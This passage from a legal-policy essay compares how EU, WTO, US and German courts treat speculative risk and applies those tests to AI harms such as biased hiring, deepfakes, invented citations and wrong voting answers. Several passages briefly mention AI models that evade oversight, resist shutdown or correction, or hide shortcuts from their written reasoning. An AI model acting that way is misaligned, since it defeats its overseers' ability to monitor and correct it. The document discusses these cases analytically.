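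The severity of the possible harm counted in the Council's favour. The judges called antibiotic resistance "a virtually irreversible phenomenon" and accepted that the EU could protect drugs that doctors hardly used yet. According to a notice from the Court of Justice of the European Union, a judge had refused in 1999 to suspend the ban while the case continued, because the danger could not be ruled out and the consequences would be very serious.

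The court went further in a companion case brought by the drug company Alpharma. The scientific committee had given no opinion on Alpharma's additive, bacitracin zinc, but the court still upheld the ban because the Council could reason from what scientists knew about other antibiotics of the same class. The court's press release, reprinted in Times Higher Education's *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002), calls this a "horizontal approach".

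The precautionary principle can also limit how lax an authority may be. Leonelli's *Judicial Review of Compliance with the Precautionary Principle from Paraquat to Blaise* describes it as an inner limit on the EU institutions' discretion. In 2007 the same court annulled the EU's approval of the weedkiller paraquat after Sweden challenged it.

### Hormones in beef

Trade law has a similar test with a different emphasis. In the 1980s the European Communities, the forerunner of the EU, banned meat from cattle treated with growth hormones. The United States and Canada, which exported such meat, complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose agreement on food safety and animal and plant health requires governments to base protective measures on a risk assessment. A panel ruled against the ban, and the WTO's Appellate Body decided the appeal, known as *EC-Hormones*, in January 1998.

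The Appellate Body held that "theoretical uncertainty" is not a risk that a government can assess. This uncertainty always remains, because science can never give absolute certainty that a substance will never harm anyone. If it were enough to justify a ban, a government could ban any import.

In other respects the Appellate Body was more generous to governments than the panel. It found nothing in the agreement that requires a risk to reach a minimum size. It also allowed governments to consider risks outside the laboratory, "in the real world where people live and work and die", including the risk that farmers will misuse a hormone that is safe when used as instructed. The assessment only has to reasonably support the measure, and a government may even rely on a minority of qualified scientists.

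The ban failed anyway. Most of the studies that the Europeans cited had found the hormones safe if farmers used them properly. Others dealt with hormones and cancer in general, without examining residues in meat. One expert, Dr Lucier, estimated that about 110,000 of every million women would get breast cancer, one of them because of hormone-treated meat. The Appellate Body calculated that this could mean up to 371 people in the EU, although it used the whole population of 371 million and the estimate covered only women. It discounted the estimate because Lucier had done no research on these residues, whereas the studies that found no danger had examined them. It did not object to the small number of cases.

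For another hormone, MGA, the Europeans relied on research into related substances. The Appellate Body found that they had no risk assessment, since no study showed how closely MGA resembled the others. The European Commission still welcomed the ruling, noting that the Appellate Body had reversed two of the panel's three conclusions.

Both *Pfizer* and *EC-Hormones* require scientific support without requiring proof. They differ most on whether evidence about one product can justify restricting another. The EU court accepted such evidence for antibiotics, and the Appellate Body rejected it for MGA, partly because the EU institutions had reliable reports on antibiotic resistance and hardly anyone had submitted evidence on MGA. The question still matters for AI because researchers can test only existing systems, and the most serious fears concern future ones.

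### Who may sue in US federal courts

The US Constitution limits federal courts to actual "cases" and "controversies". Anyone who sues there must therefore have standing, which means a concrete and personal injury that the defendant caused and a court can remedy. The injury must also be "actual or imminent", not conjectural or hypothetical.

In the US Supreme Court case *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), conservation groups challenged a rule that exempted federal agencies from consulting about endangered species when they supported projects abroad. Two members described how this would hurt them. Joyce Kelly had visited the Nile crocodile's habitat in Egypt in 1986 and hoped to go back. Amy Skilbred had visited Sri Lanka in 1981 and hoped to return to see elephants and leopards. Asked when, she mentioned the civil war there and answered, "Not next year, I will say."

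The court held that such "some day" intentions did not show an imminent injury, and the groups lost. Justice Kennedy agreed with the result but admitted that requiring the two women to buy plane tickets might seem trivial. The majority assumed for the sake of argument that the projects threatened the animals, so Skilbred's injury could be hypothetical even if the danger to the elephants was real.

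Lawyers, journalists and human rights groups brought the US Supreme Court's *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013) against a law that let the government monitor foreigners abroad. They feared that it would intercept their conversations with foreign contacts. By five votes to four, the court ruled that a threatened injury must be "certainly impending" and that theirs depended on five uncertain steps:

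1. The government would target their contacts.
2. It would use this law and not one of its other powers.
3. A special court would approve the surveillance.
4. The government would succeed in intercepting the contacts' communications.
5. The intercepted communications would include conversations with the people suing.

A long chain of this kind can be improbable even when each step is likely. If each of five steps had an 80% chance once the previous one had happened, the whole chain would have a 33% chance. The majority did not calculate a probability. Justice Breyer, dissenting, thought the interception was as likely as most future events that common sense predicts. Some plaintiffs had also paid for precautions, such as travelling to meet people in person. The majority refused to count these costs because otherwise anyone could obtain standing by spending money on a fear.

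Future harm can still be enough. The majority in *Clapper* distinguished an earlier case in which farmers sued over genetically engineered alfalfa because they feared it would cross with their crops. They had evidence that growers were planting the engineered seed in all the major seed-producing areas and that bees carry alfalfa pollen at least two to ten miles. The evidence about bees was decisive because it showed a known mechanism for the harm, whereas the claim in *Clapper* relied on a guess about officials' decisions.

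In the third case, the credit agency TransUnion sold an alert that flagged customers as possible matches for a government list of suspected terrorists and drug traffickers. According to Midpage's *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), the agency compared only first and last names, which produced many false alarms. A car dealer refused to sell to Sergio Ramirez after seeing the alert, and he sued on behalf of 8,185 people.

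TransUnion had sent reports with the misleading alert to outside businesses for only 1,853 people, according to the Federalist Society. The court compared their injury to defamation, in a passage quoted by Constitutional Law Reporter (2021), and let them claim damages. No potential lender had seen the alerts in the other 6,332 people's files, and the court did not let them claim damages.

Under the US Supreme Court's decision in *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez*, someone who seeks a court order to prevent a harm can rely on a future risk if it is "sufficiently imminent and substantial", but someone who seeks damages cannot rely on the risk alone. A false alert in a person's file might therefore justify an order to correct the file but not damages.

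The ruling also limits what Congress can achieve by giving people a right to sue. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Lessons for a Federal Private Right of Action in US Privacy Law* warns lawmakers that the court now gives less weight to their view of what counts as a privacy harm. Even if Congress let every citizen sue over a dangerous AI system, federal judges could still dismiss most of the cases.

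### Residual risk and future freedom in Germany

German constitutional law has addressed the harder question of how much risk a legislature may impose on everyone. In 1978 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled on a fast breeder nuclear reactor under construction at Kalkar. A nearby farmer had challenged the building permit, and a lower court had asked whether the law could allow such reactors at all.

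The judges decided that it could. They reasoned that a legislature required to exclude every danger with absolute certainty could license almost no technology, because human knowledge has limits. The Atomic Energy Act allowed a licence only if the operator took the precautions that current science and technology required. The court read this to mean that serious damage had to be practically impossible by that standard. German lawyers call the uncertainty beyond the limits of "practical reason" residual risk, and all citizens must bear it. The court added that the legislature might have to reconsider if later developments undermined its decision.

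In March 2021 the same court considered a harm that was decades away. Germany's climate act of 2019 required a 55% cut in greenhouse gas emissions from 1990 levels by 2030, but it largely left open how emissions would fall after that. The complainants included several young people. The court found that the state had not breached its duty to protect them from climate change itself, but it objected to how the act spread the emission cuts over time.

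The government's environmental advisers had estimated that Germany could emit another 6.7 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from 2020 onwards. The emissions the act allowed up to 2030 would use up most of that. Since nearly everything people do still causes emissions, the cuts needed afterwards could restrict almost every kind of freedom. The judges therefore treated the act as already affecting the complainants' future freedom, and they gave the legislature until the end of 2022 to set out the path after 2030. Parliament amended the act within months, raising the 2030 target to 65% and bringing the date for climate neutrality forward to 2045.

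In *Lujan*, Skilbred lost because she could not say when she would travel, but the young Germans won over restrictions they might face in the 2030s. The German judges could rely on arithmetic and on the difficulty of removing carbon dioxide from the air. They also accepted the claim even though the act affected everyone in the country, whereas US courts generally reject a grievance that a person merely shares with all other citizens.

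### What the tests govern

Standing rules determine who may sue in US federal court, not how dangerous something is or whether Congress should act on it. The majority in *Clapper* said the doctrine keeps judges from taking over the powers of the elected branches. When a federal court calls a harm too speculative, it leaves the matter to Congress and the president, who can hold hearings, pay for research or pass a law. In 2022, for example, Congress legislated on catastrophic risks that nobody could have sued over.

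US courts also demand little evidence when they review ordinary economic laws. In *FCC v. Beach Communications* (1993), a cable television case, the Supreme Court held that such a law may rest on "rational speculation unsupported by evidence or empirical data". Congress may therefore generally act on a risk that would be far too remote to support a lawsuit. Laws that restrict speech face a much stricter test, which could matter for rules on what AI systems may publish.

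The tests in *Pfizer* and *EC-Hormones* apply to measures an authority has already taken, which in both cases were bans on products. Neither case limits a government that only wants to study a danger or write an emergency plan. *Pfizer* requires a scientific assessment before a ban, so a parliament that refuses to fund research because a threat is hypothetical makes it harder to act lawfully later. The agreement applied in *EC-Hormones* covers food, pests and diseases, so it offers only an analogy for AI.

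The German decisions bind the legislature itself. Kalkar concerns how much danger the legislature may permit, and the climate order shows that its inaction can be unconstitutional. Neither decision prevents the legislature from preparing for something that may never happen.

### Hiring software and loss of control under each test

Biased hiring software and loss of human control over AI are at opposite ends of most lists of AI risks. The table gives the likely result for each under the courts' tests. Courts have not yet applied most of these tests to AI, so the entries are predictions.

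| Test | Biased hiring software | Loss of human control |
|---|---|---|
| *Pfizer* | Evidence is sufficient for restrictions | Possibly sufficient, after an expert assessment |
| *EC-Hormones*, by analogy | Sufficient if studies cover the software in question | Doubtful, since the evidence concerns other systems |
| US standing | Rejected applicants can sue | Almost nobody can sue at present |
| Kalkar | More than a residual risk | Not yet shown to be a residual risk |
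| Climate order | Adds little | Would need proof that delay forces harsh limits later |

A woman rejected by a biased hiring program has a concrete injury and can sue the employer for damages. Her main difficulty is finding out what happened. But *TransUnion* could bar damages claims by many others whom the same program treats unfairly. Suppose a company gives biased scores to 10,000 people and sends only 2,000 to employers. The other 8,000 people would probably have no claim for damages, even though biased scoring is a well-documented present-day harm.

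Suppose a citizen sues to stop a company from training a powerful AI model, for fear that people will lose control of it. Before the citizen was harmed, the company would have to succeed in building the model, and the model would have to pursue something its makers did not intend, get past their safeguards, defeat attempts to shut it down and injure this particular citizen. That chain looks much like the one in *Clapper*, and a judge would almost certainly dismiss the case. Better evidence of how the harm would happen could change this, as it did for the alfalfa farmers. If a model already in use were resisting correction, for example, several of the steps would no longer be guesses.

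*Pfizer* gives regulators more latitude. Suppose the EU restricted a type of AI system to prevent loss of control. A thought experiment would not be enough to defend the restriction in court, but tests in which existing models evaded oversight might be. The EU could cite *Alpharma* to argue that evidence about related systems counts, and *Pfizer* to argue that irreversible harm justifies more caution. A company challenging the restriction could best reply by citing *EC-Hormones* to argue that a laboratory test of one model is weak evidence about a different model in ordinary use. The outcome would probably depend on how closely the tested models resembled the restricted system, so research on that point would be valuable to both sides.

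Under Kalkar, citizens have to accept a residual risk, which the German court understood as what remains after operators have taken every precaution that science requires and experts can regard serious damage as practically impossible. A government might misuse the idea by applying it to loss of control of AI. Engineers could at least try to show that a reactor meets the court's standard by studying how its pumps and valves fail, but AI researchers have no agreed method of showing that people will keep control of a much more capable system. Bias in a hiring program is not a residual risk either, because employers can measure and reduce it.

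The climate order is the hardest to apply to AI. The judges relied on a constitutional article that protects the natural foundations of life, and on an estimate of how much carbon dioxide Germany could still emit. A complainant in an AI case would have to show that today's weak rules will make severe restrictions unavoidable later, perhaps because the economy will depend on systems that nobody can safely switch off. This argument is coherent, but nobody can quantify it yet.

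### What the law loses by treating harms as risks

Partly because suing is difficult, legislators have turned to risk regulation, in which an expert agency tries to reduce harm in advance across a whole population. In *The Developing Law of AI* (2023), Margot Kaminski, a law professor at the University of Colorado, notes that AI harms often affect society at large, that their causes are hard to trace, and that some are still only risks of future harm. All of this obstructs lawsuits and favours regulation. Kaminski nevertheless thinks that lawmakers give something up by choosing regulation, often without noticing.

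Laws that regulate risk usually assume that people will use the technology. Kaminski writes that we choose to take risks, whereas we choose to avoid harms. Researchers found, for example, that facial recognition programs trained mostly on white men's faces were bad at identifying black women. A regulator who treats this as a risk to manage will ask for better training data. The improved program may then recognise everyone equally well, and the regulator may never consider whether the police should be scanning faces in the street at all.

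Risk assessments also tend to leave out harms that are hard to count. An agency can compare error rates, but it has no unit for the loss of dignity or autonomy when a program decides somebody's future without explanation. Kaminski, in *Regulating the Risks of AI*, adds that regulators can disguise political decisions as technical ones. For example, statistics cannot settle whether a hiring program may wrongly reject 2% or 5% of good candidates, because the answer depends on fairness and cost. The court in *Pfizer* avoided this confusion by openly giving politicians the decision about acceptable risk.

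Injured people may lose most when risk regulation replaces lawsuits, because it typically does not compensate anyone. A rejected job applicant may see the regulator correct the program and still get neither the job nor any money. Regulators also lose information, because lawsuits reveal new kinds of harm as well as making companies pay for them. Kaminski warns that regulated companies can capture attempts to replace this feedback.

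These losses depend on the kind of risk regulation, and Kaminski distinguishes four models. The first is a heavily numerical one that US agencies developed between the 1960s and the 1980s. The second, found in US environmental law, uses risk assessment as a form of democratic oversight. In the third, a British model, regulators direct their staff to the largest risks. In the fourth, organisations manage their own risks under voluntary standards. AI laws have mostly used a light version of risk regulation, in which companies assess the impact of their own systems. Risk regulation can also end in a ban, as it did in *Pfizer*, and Kaminski wants lawmakers to combine it with bans and with the right to sue.

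Treating a threat only as a risk can also do more harm when the threat already has victims. Biased hiring does, and a law that only manages it as a risk could leave them worse off than an ordinary discrimination claim would. Nobody can yet claim compensation for a loss of human control over AI, because it has not happened, so treating it as a risk takes nothing away from a victim.

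## Placing threats to knowledge

Epistemological threats include both damage to public knowledge and limits on what anyone can find out about an AI system. A legislature can treat the damage much like fraud, because it has victims and often a culprit. The limits are harder to legislate on because they weaken the estimates that lawmakers use to rank every other risk.

### How forgery weakens genuine evidence

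Deepfakes are realistic AI forgeries of a person's face or voice. Once the public learns that they are cheap to make, people who cannot tell forged recordings from genuine ones become less sure of all recordings. If a politician then calls a genuine recording a fake, some people will suspend judgement, even if the politician offers no evidence. *Deep Fakes*, by the law professors Chesney and Citron (2019), calls this benefit to the politician the "liar's dividend".

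Suppose one in 100 damaging recordings of politicians is forged. A listener who cannot check them can be 99% confident that any one of them is genuine. If 40 in 100 are forged, the same listener can be only 60% confident, even though the genuine recordings are as good as before. Public warnings add to the problem because, as Chesney and Citron point out, the liar's dividend grows as people learn about deepfakes.

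People already try to discredit recordings by suggesting they are fake. Tesla's lawyers argued that a court should disregard Elon Musk's past remarks on the safety of self-driving cars because they could be deepfakes, according to the Brennan Center's *Deepfakes, Elections, and Shrinking the Liar's Dividend*. Its other examples include Jim Fouts, an American mayor who called tapes of his derogatory comments "phony", although experts had confirmed the tapes were authentic.

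The main experimental evidence comes from *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2025). In five survey experiments, the researchers described real political scandals to over 15,000 Americans and varied the politician's response. False claims of misinformation raised support for the politician among voters of different parties, and worked better than apologising or staying silent. The researchers suggested that such claims may make people unsure what happened, or may rally the politician's supporters against an opponent who seems to be attacking unfairly. Supporters can rally without believing that anything was forged, so better detection tools might do little to prevent that effect.

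The same research also gives some reasons for optimism. Williamson notes in *How politicians' claims of "fake news" undermine political accountability* that the excuse was less successful when there was video of the wrongdoing. *Cry Fake News and Gain Support*, a summary of the research, reports that fact-checking could eliminate the benefit in another experiment. However, respondents were answering a survey, not voting. The first version of the article also appeared in 2024, when AI video was much less convincing than it is now, so people may since have become more willing to doubt a video.

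### Invented citations in court

A language model produces text that resembles the text it learned from. When a user asks for a precedent, it can produce a correctly formatted citation, with plausible surnames, a court, a year and a page number, whether or not the case exists. A lawyer who is short of time, or a person who cannot afford a lawyer, copies the citation into a filing without looking it up. Usually the other side or the judge searches for the case and cannot find it. If nobody searches, the court may rely on it. In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), the Georgia Court of Appeals set aside an order in a divorce dispute because the trial judge had relied on cases that apparently did not exist.

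The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, which Hicks (2026) recounts in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*. In 2023 a federal judge in Manhattan penalised two lawyers for a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up, observing that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'". Most later cases have involved people representing themselves, but lawyers still get caught. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that a federal judge barred a California lawyer from a Massachusetts insurance case and ordered the lawyer to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs.

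Some legal research tools search a collection of real documents before writing an answer. This helps, but they can still misdescribe a real case, a kind of error known as hallucination. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33%, though newer tools probably do better.

Damien Charlotin, a researcher who teaches at HEC Paris, has kept a public database of court decisions, not filings, in such cases since April 2025. He explains in *AI Hallucination Cases* that an accusation alone is not normally enough for inclusion, and that the court must have found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material. The database grew from 149 cases in June 2025 to 690 that December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down* (2025). It had reached 2,334 by 23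 November 2026, when Robert (2026) interviewed Charlotin for *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. A separate British list kept by the barrister Matthew Lee recently reached 100, including suspected cases, according to his *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases* (2026).

The problem now seems to be shrinking. Charlotin counted 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the first part of the fourth. He attributes the fall mostly to better AI models, but delays in adding cases to the database probably exaggerate it. The database held 2,184 cases on 10 October, according to the legal AI vendor Vaquill (2026), and Charlotin added 150 over the next six weeks. At least 33 of these belong to earlier periods, because only 117 cases date from the fourth quarter. The counts for the latest quarters will probably rise in the same way.

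Errors may also be getting harder to spot. In *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (2026), Markus Brinsa describes a Delaware lawyer who removed invented quotation marks from a brief but left the false statements of law in place. A search for the case name would not catch this kind of error.

Charlotin doubts that there are many cases, "all things considered", and courts do handle millions of disputes a year. Nobody knows how many invented citations go unnoticed, but courts are well placed to limit the damage because judges and opponents can check a citation against a public record. People who hear a disputed recording of a private conversation usually have nothing to check it against.

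### Wrong answers about voting

Election officials also publish the correct answers to questions about voting, but a voter who relies on a chatbot may never see them. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports the results of a large test that the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned before the US midterm elections of November 2026. The test covered seven AI products: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two AI features in Google Search. The researchers took their questions word for word from Google's popular search suggestions, covering 63 close races.

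In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% contained an error that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline or going to vote on the wrong day. The choice of product affected accuracy more than the question did. Claude's voting answers were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten. Voting questions asked in Spanish produced a refusal, an error or no answer 32% of the time, compared with 14% for the same questions in English.

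McQue (2026) covered the test and the companies' replies for NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers*, and Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises them. Anthropic, which makes Claude, said that some safeguards may have been inactive because the researchers ran part of the test through a programming interface for developers. The nonprofit replied that it had compared Claude's answers there with those on the ordinary website and found them similar. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers.

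OpenAI objected that the experiment tried to elicit a particular response and did not reflect normal use. That objection fits a different test, NPR's own, in which reporters pressed five chatbots to suggest candidates and four did so after two or three prompts. It is less convincing when the questions are ones people actually type into Google.

Other tests also found many errors. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) found that 29% of answers to general questions in English in September 2026 were incomplete, inaccurate or outdated, and that 12% could have misled voters. One model gave the wrong date for election day in two answers. In *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, Schaul and Duncan (2026) report that The Washington Post asked six chatbots for voter guides for addresses in every US county. Many of the mistakes came from websites that seemed to be partly written by AI, so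 one system's errors can end up in another system's answers.

None of these tests measured how many people lost a vote. They also provide little evidence about whether voters would have done better without a chatbot, since search engines return bad pages too. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found that chatbots debunked false stories about three-quarters of the time. One expert thought a teacher would be "ecstatic" if that share of students got the answers right with a search engine. A chatbot may therefore improve what voters know about propaganda and still give them the wrong registration deadline.

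### What nobody can find out about a system

Engineers can read an ordinary computer program line by line. If it rejects job applicants because of their sex, they can find the instruction and delete it. An AI model contains billions of numbers adjusted during training, and no single number means "reject women". People call such a model opaque because they can see what goes in and what comes out, but researchers can so far only partly explain what happens in between.

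Developers therefore rely on tests, which also have limits. If a company runs 1,000 tests for a dangerous behaviour and never sees it, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at the usual 95% level of confidence. If people use the model ten million times a day, that would allow up to 30,000 failures daily. This calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use.

A test may also miss a sudden change between versions. A company could find no sign of a dangerous ability in March and train a model in June that has it. Testing more often would shorten the gap, but testers can only look for abilities they have thought of.

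Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this isn't a reliable record of what the model did for inspectors to use. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google described a training run that accidentally penalised shortcuts in a model's written reasoning. Afterwards, the model mentioned shortcuts less but often still took them.

Regulators usually know even less than developers do. A company can keep its model and test results secret, so some of what seems unknown is known to the company but not to the public. Lawmakers can remove this secrecy by giving inspectors a right to see the results, but that does not help when nobody, including the company, has an explanation.

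### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

How much this ignorance matters depends on whether people can still quantify the danger. Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati distinguish the possible situations in *AI-Related Risk and Uncertainty*, a chapter of *Bridging the Gap Between AI and Reality* (Steffen, 2025).

With risk in the narrow sense, people know the possible outcomes and the probability of each. A fair die has a one-in-six chance of landing on any given number.

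With ordinary uncertainty, people do not know the exact probability but can defend a range. For example, if a tester asks a new chatbot 200 typical questions about voting and it gets 20 wrong, its true error rate is probably between 7% and 15%.

Under deep uncertainty, which Zanotti and colleagues call severe uncertainty, nobody can defend any probability for an outcome. Before companies released general-purpose models to the public, experts could foresee somebody tricking one into writing malicious software, but they had no sound basis for estimating how likely this was. People find unanticipated uses for such models, so the makers cannot list every misuse or everyone it would affect. Companies that keep their software secret make prediction harder still.

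Deep uncertainty undermines the usual method of ranking risks by expected loss. Suppose a committee considers a disaster that would cost $1 trillion. If it guesses a 1% chance, the expected loss is $10 billion, but if it guesses 0.01%, the expected loss is $100 million. The disaster could rank near the top or near the bottom, depending on the guess. It would be better to list the probability as unknown and note what research might narrow it down. Lawmakers should not present a guess as a measurement, but they can still act on incomplete evidence.

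Uncertainty can also shrink once millions of people use a system, because investigators can then count its failures and estimate a range for a risk that was unknown. This works for frequent errors, such as wrong voting dates, but not for a disaster that would happen only once.

### Three ways to place the class

A committee drafting a bill on chatbots that answer questions about voting, for example, could treat threats to knowledge as present-day threats, as a separate class, or as a property of every risk on its list, and each choice would produce a different bill.

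Some evidence supports treating them as present-day threats. The AI Democracy Projects' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* (2024) contrasted "spectacular hypothetical harms" with the "steady erosion of the truth" through hundreds of small mistakes. In those tests, four of five chatbots wrongly told Nevadans that they could not register in the weeks before an election, according to PBS's *Chatbot info on U.S. elections is inaccurate, misleading*. A drafter who takes this approach writes ordinary rules against specific conduct. The bill might require a company to correct a wrong deadline within a day of hearing from election officials, and a regulator could check compliance by repeating a test like October's. But such a bill would do nothing about opaque models, and it would treat a gradual loss of trust as a series of unrelated errors.

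If threats to knowledge are treated as a separate class, they would get their own statute and probably their own agency. Someone would then be responsible for problems that cross departments, such as the liar's dividend, which affects courts, elections and journalism. But these threats have little in common. Judges are best placed to deal with invented citations, election officials know the correct deadlines, and engineers are needed to study opaque models. A single agency would duplicate the work of all three. It might also have to decide which news is true, and Chesney and Citron warn that a US government body that did this would conflict with the constitutional protection of free speech.

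The remaining approach treats ignorance as a property of every risk. For each risk on its list, the committee records the evidence for its estimate, how wrong the estimate could be and who can check it. Zanotti and colleagues give good grounds for this by showing that uncertainty can affect a risk's hazard, exposure and vulnerability. A drafter would then add information duties to every bill. The voting bill would require companies to keep samples of their answers, report serious errors and let election officials run tests. Used alone, this approach would overlook the liar's dividend, which is itself a harm and not just a gap in the evidence about another harm.

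The committee can place the two meanings of "epistemological" separately. Damage to public knowledge belongs with present-day threats where tests or court records document it, as they do for invented citations and wrong answers about voting. The liar's dividend belongs there too, although the evidence for it is better for written reports than for video. Ignorance about a system can be a property of any risk, present-day or hypothetical, since a hiring program in use today can be as opaque as an imagined superintelligence. A separate class for epistemological threats is most useful for shared facilities, such as public archives and labelling standards, that help against many threats but no single department wants to pay for.

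### Laws that already apply

Courts can punish invented citations under old rules. US federal rules already require anyone who signs a filing to make a reasonable inquiry first, and the judge in *Mata* relied on that duty. Some courts now spell out the duty to check citations. The UNC Law Library reports that one US state has amended its rules to require filers to verify that their authorities "exist and are accurately cited".

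Rules on disputed recordings are less settled. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 901, a party only has to offer enough evidence for a jury to find that an item is what the party claims. Forgers can exploit this low threshold, but raising it would help liars keep genuine recordings out. The committee that drafts the federal rules has considered a compromise. A party alleging an AI forgery would first have to offer enough evidence for a jury to reasonably find one. If it did, the other side would have to prove that the item is more likely than not authentic. The committee decided in 2025 to keep this draft in reserve. That August it published a different proposal, Rule 707, which would apply the reliability standards for expert witnesses to some machine-generated evidence. Even if adopted, Rule 707 could not take effect before December 2027.

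Several governments require labels on synthetic content. China has done so since September 2025. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to add machine-readable marks to AI-generated output, and people who publish deepfakes to disclose them. These duties began in August 2026, though companies had a few extra months to add the marks to systems already on the market. California set its law, which covers the largest providers, to start the same month.

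US federal law on deepfakes mostly protects the people they depict. Since May 2026, the Take It Down Act of 2025 has required platforms to remove intimate images posted without consent, including forged ones, within 48 hours of a valid request. Election deepfakes are harder to regulate. Chesney and Citron noted in 2019 that courts had repeatedly struck down bans on election lies but had upheld rules requiring political advertisers to identify themselves. They thought a duty to disclose forgeries might therefore survive in court, though it would not stop foreign intelligence services.

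Labels work best when publishers are honest. A forger can leave the label off, and the audience may then trust the forgery more because it has none. Labels also do little to reduce the liar's dividend, because a politician can say that the forger removed the label. To defend a genuine recording, its maker needs proof of where it came from, such as a digital signature that the camera adds while recording. Labels also don't make a chatbot's answers about voting more accurate.

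Duties to explain decisions are older. US lenders have had to give specific reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation has given people subject to certain fully automated decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" since 2018. The Court of Justice interpreted that right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) in February 2025, after a mobile phone company had refused a customer a cheap contract because of an automated credit check. It ruled that the company must explain in understandable terms how it used the person's data, and that a complex formula is not enough. The AI Act adds a right to an explanation of decisions based on high-risk systems, but EU lawmakers have postponed the main rules for those systems until late 2027.

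A company with an opaque model may be unable to give the true reason for a decision, and could comply by giving a plausible one instead. The Court of Justice suggested telling people how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is easier to check. For example, a woman rejected for a job could learn whether the program would have accepted the same application from a man. The company can check this by rerunning the program with that one detail changed, even if nobody understands how the model works.

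## Deciding whether present-day harms should come first

Many AI researchers and lawyers want legislatures to deal with present-day harms before hypothetical ones. They give different reasons, which together make an argument with six premises:

1. There is solid proof of present-day harms.
2. Present-day harms have identifiable victims.
3. Law works best on known facts.
4. Forecasts of technology are poor.
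5. Legislative time is scarce.
6. Talk of catastrophe serves large companies.

Premises 1 to 4 suggest that a law on present-day harms is more likely to do good than a law on hypothetical threats. They do not show that present-day harms should come first, because a legislature with unlimited time could pass both laws. That conclusion also depends on the claims that legislative time is scarce and that attention to catastrophe crowds out attention to other harms. Critics use premise 6, which is about motives, to explain why hypothetical threats get so much attention.

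Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, made an early version of the argument for putting present-day harms first in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2017), a primer for lawmakers. He warned that too much attention to an AI apocalypse could distract them from more immediate problems. *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks* (Sætra and Danaher, 2023) quotes his later reply to the Statement on AI Risk. He wrote that if AI threatens humanity, it does so by accelerating trends such as inequality, and that lawmakers should attend to what is "actually happening", such as bias and loss of privacy.

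### Proof and victims

People on both sides of the dispute accept that AI already does harm. In 2023 board members of ELLIS, a European organisation of machine-learning researchers, wrote in The Conversation that ten problems should have priority, including biased algorithms, invented facts and low pay for workers who label training data. Brauner and Chan, who helped organise the Statement on AI Risk, give two examples of present harm. The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud based on AI risk profiles, and pushed them into poverty by demanding large repayments. An American health system tried to direct care to the patients who needed it most, but its algorithm measured need by past spending. Since less money had been spent on Black patients, the algorithm discriminated against them.

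In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) argues that proof is the wrong standard for a possible disaster, because the worse a failure would be, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Hospitals and courts already adjust their standards of proof in this way. An emergency room treats many people for heart attacks they are not having, because missing a real one could be fatal. A criminal court lets some guilty people go, because convicting an innocent person is worse.

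Price's main example is the space shuttle Challenger. The day before its launch in January 1986, engineers at the contractor Thiokol warned that rubber seals in the booster rockets could fail in the cold, though they had no large trials to prove it. NASA officials objected, Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers, and seven people died. NASA's management had aimed for a one-in-100,000 chance of catastrophic failure, while its engineers put the chance at about one in 100. For AI that might kill everyone, Price suggests the accident rate of commercial aviation, roughly one serious accident in ten million flights, as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk.

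Critics reply that this reasoning can justify almost anything. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023), Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues compare it to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God, however unlikely it is that God exists, because hell would be infinitely bad. If extinction counts as an infinite loss, it outranks every other problem even if it is almost impossible, because an infinite loss multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite. Price answers that experts' estimates of the probability of an AI disaster are far from tiny.

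A committee can avoid an infinite expected loss by counting only people alive now. A one-in-10,000 chance of killing eight billion people is an expected loss of 800,000 lives, which the committee can compare with other risks. The one-in-10,000 figure would still be a guess. Price gives a good reason to investigate an unproven threat, but the committee can do that and still legislate on proven harms first.

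The premise about victims is partly moral. The ELLIS board members contrast uncontrolled superintelligence with the 3.6 billion people who are highly vulnerable to climate change and the 2 billion affected by conflict, whom they call "real human beings whose lives are in severe danger today". But biased hiring software does not cause those dangers either. If the number of people now in danger set lawmakers' priorities, most AI laws would rank below action on war and climate change.

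AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated decision-making, offers a better, rights-based version of the premise. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp object to moral reasoning that lets the interests of countless future people outweigh any wrong done today. On their view, if a program rejects a woman because of her sex, she has a claim that benefits to other people cannot cancel. They still accept that future people matter and that governments should take long-term risks seriously.

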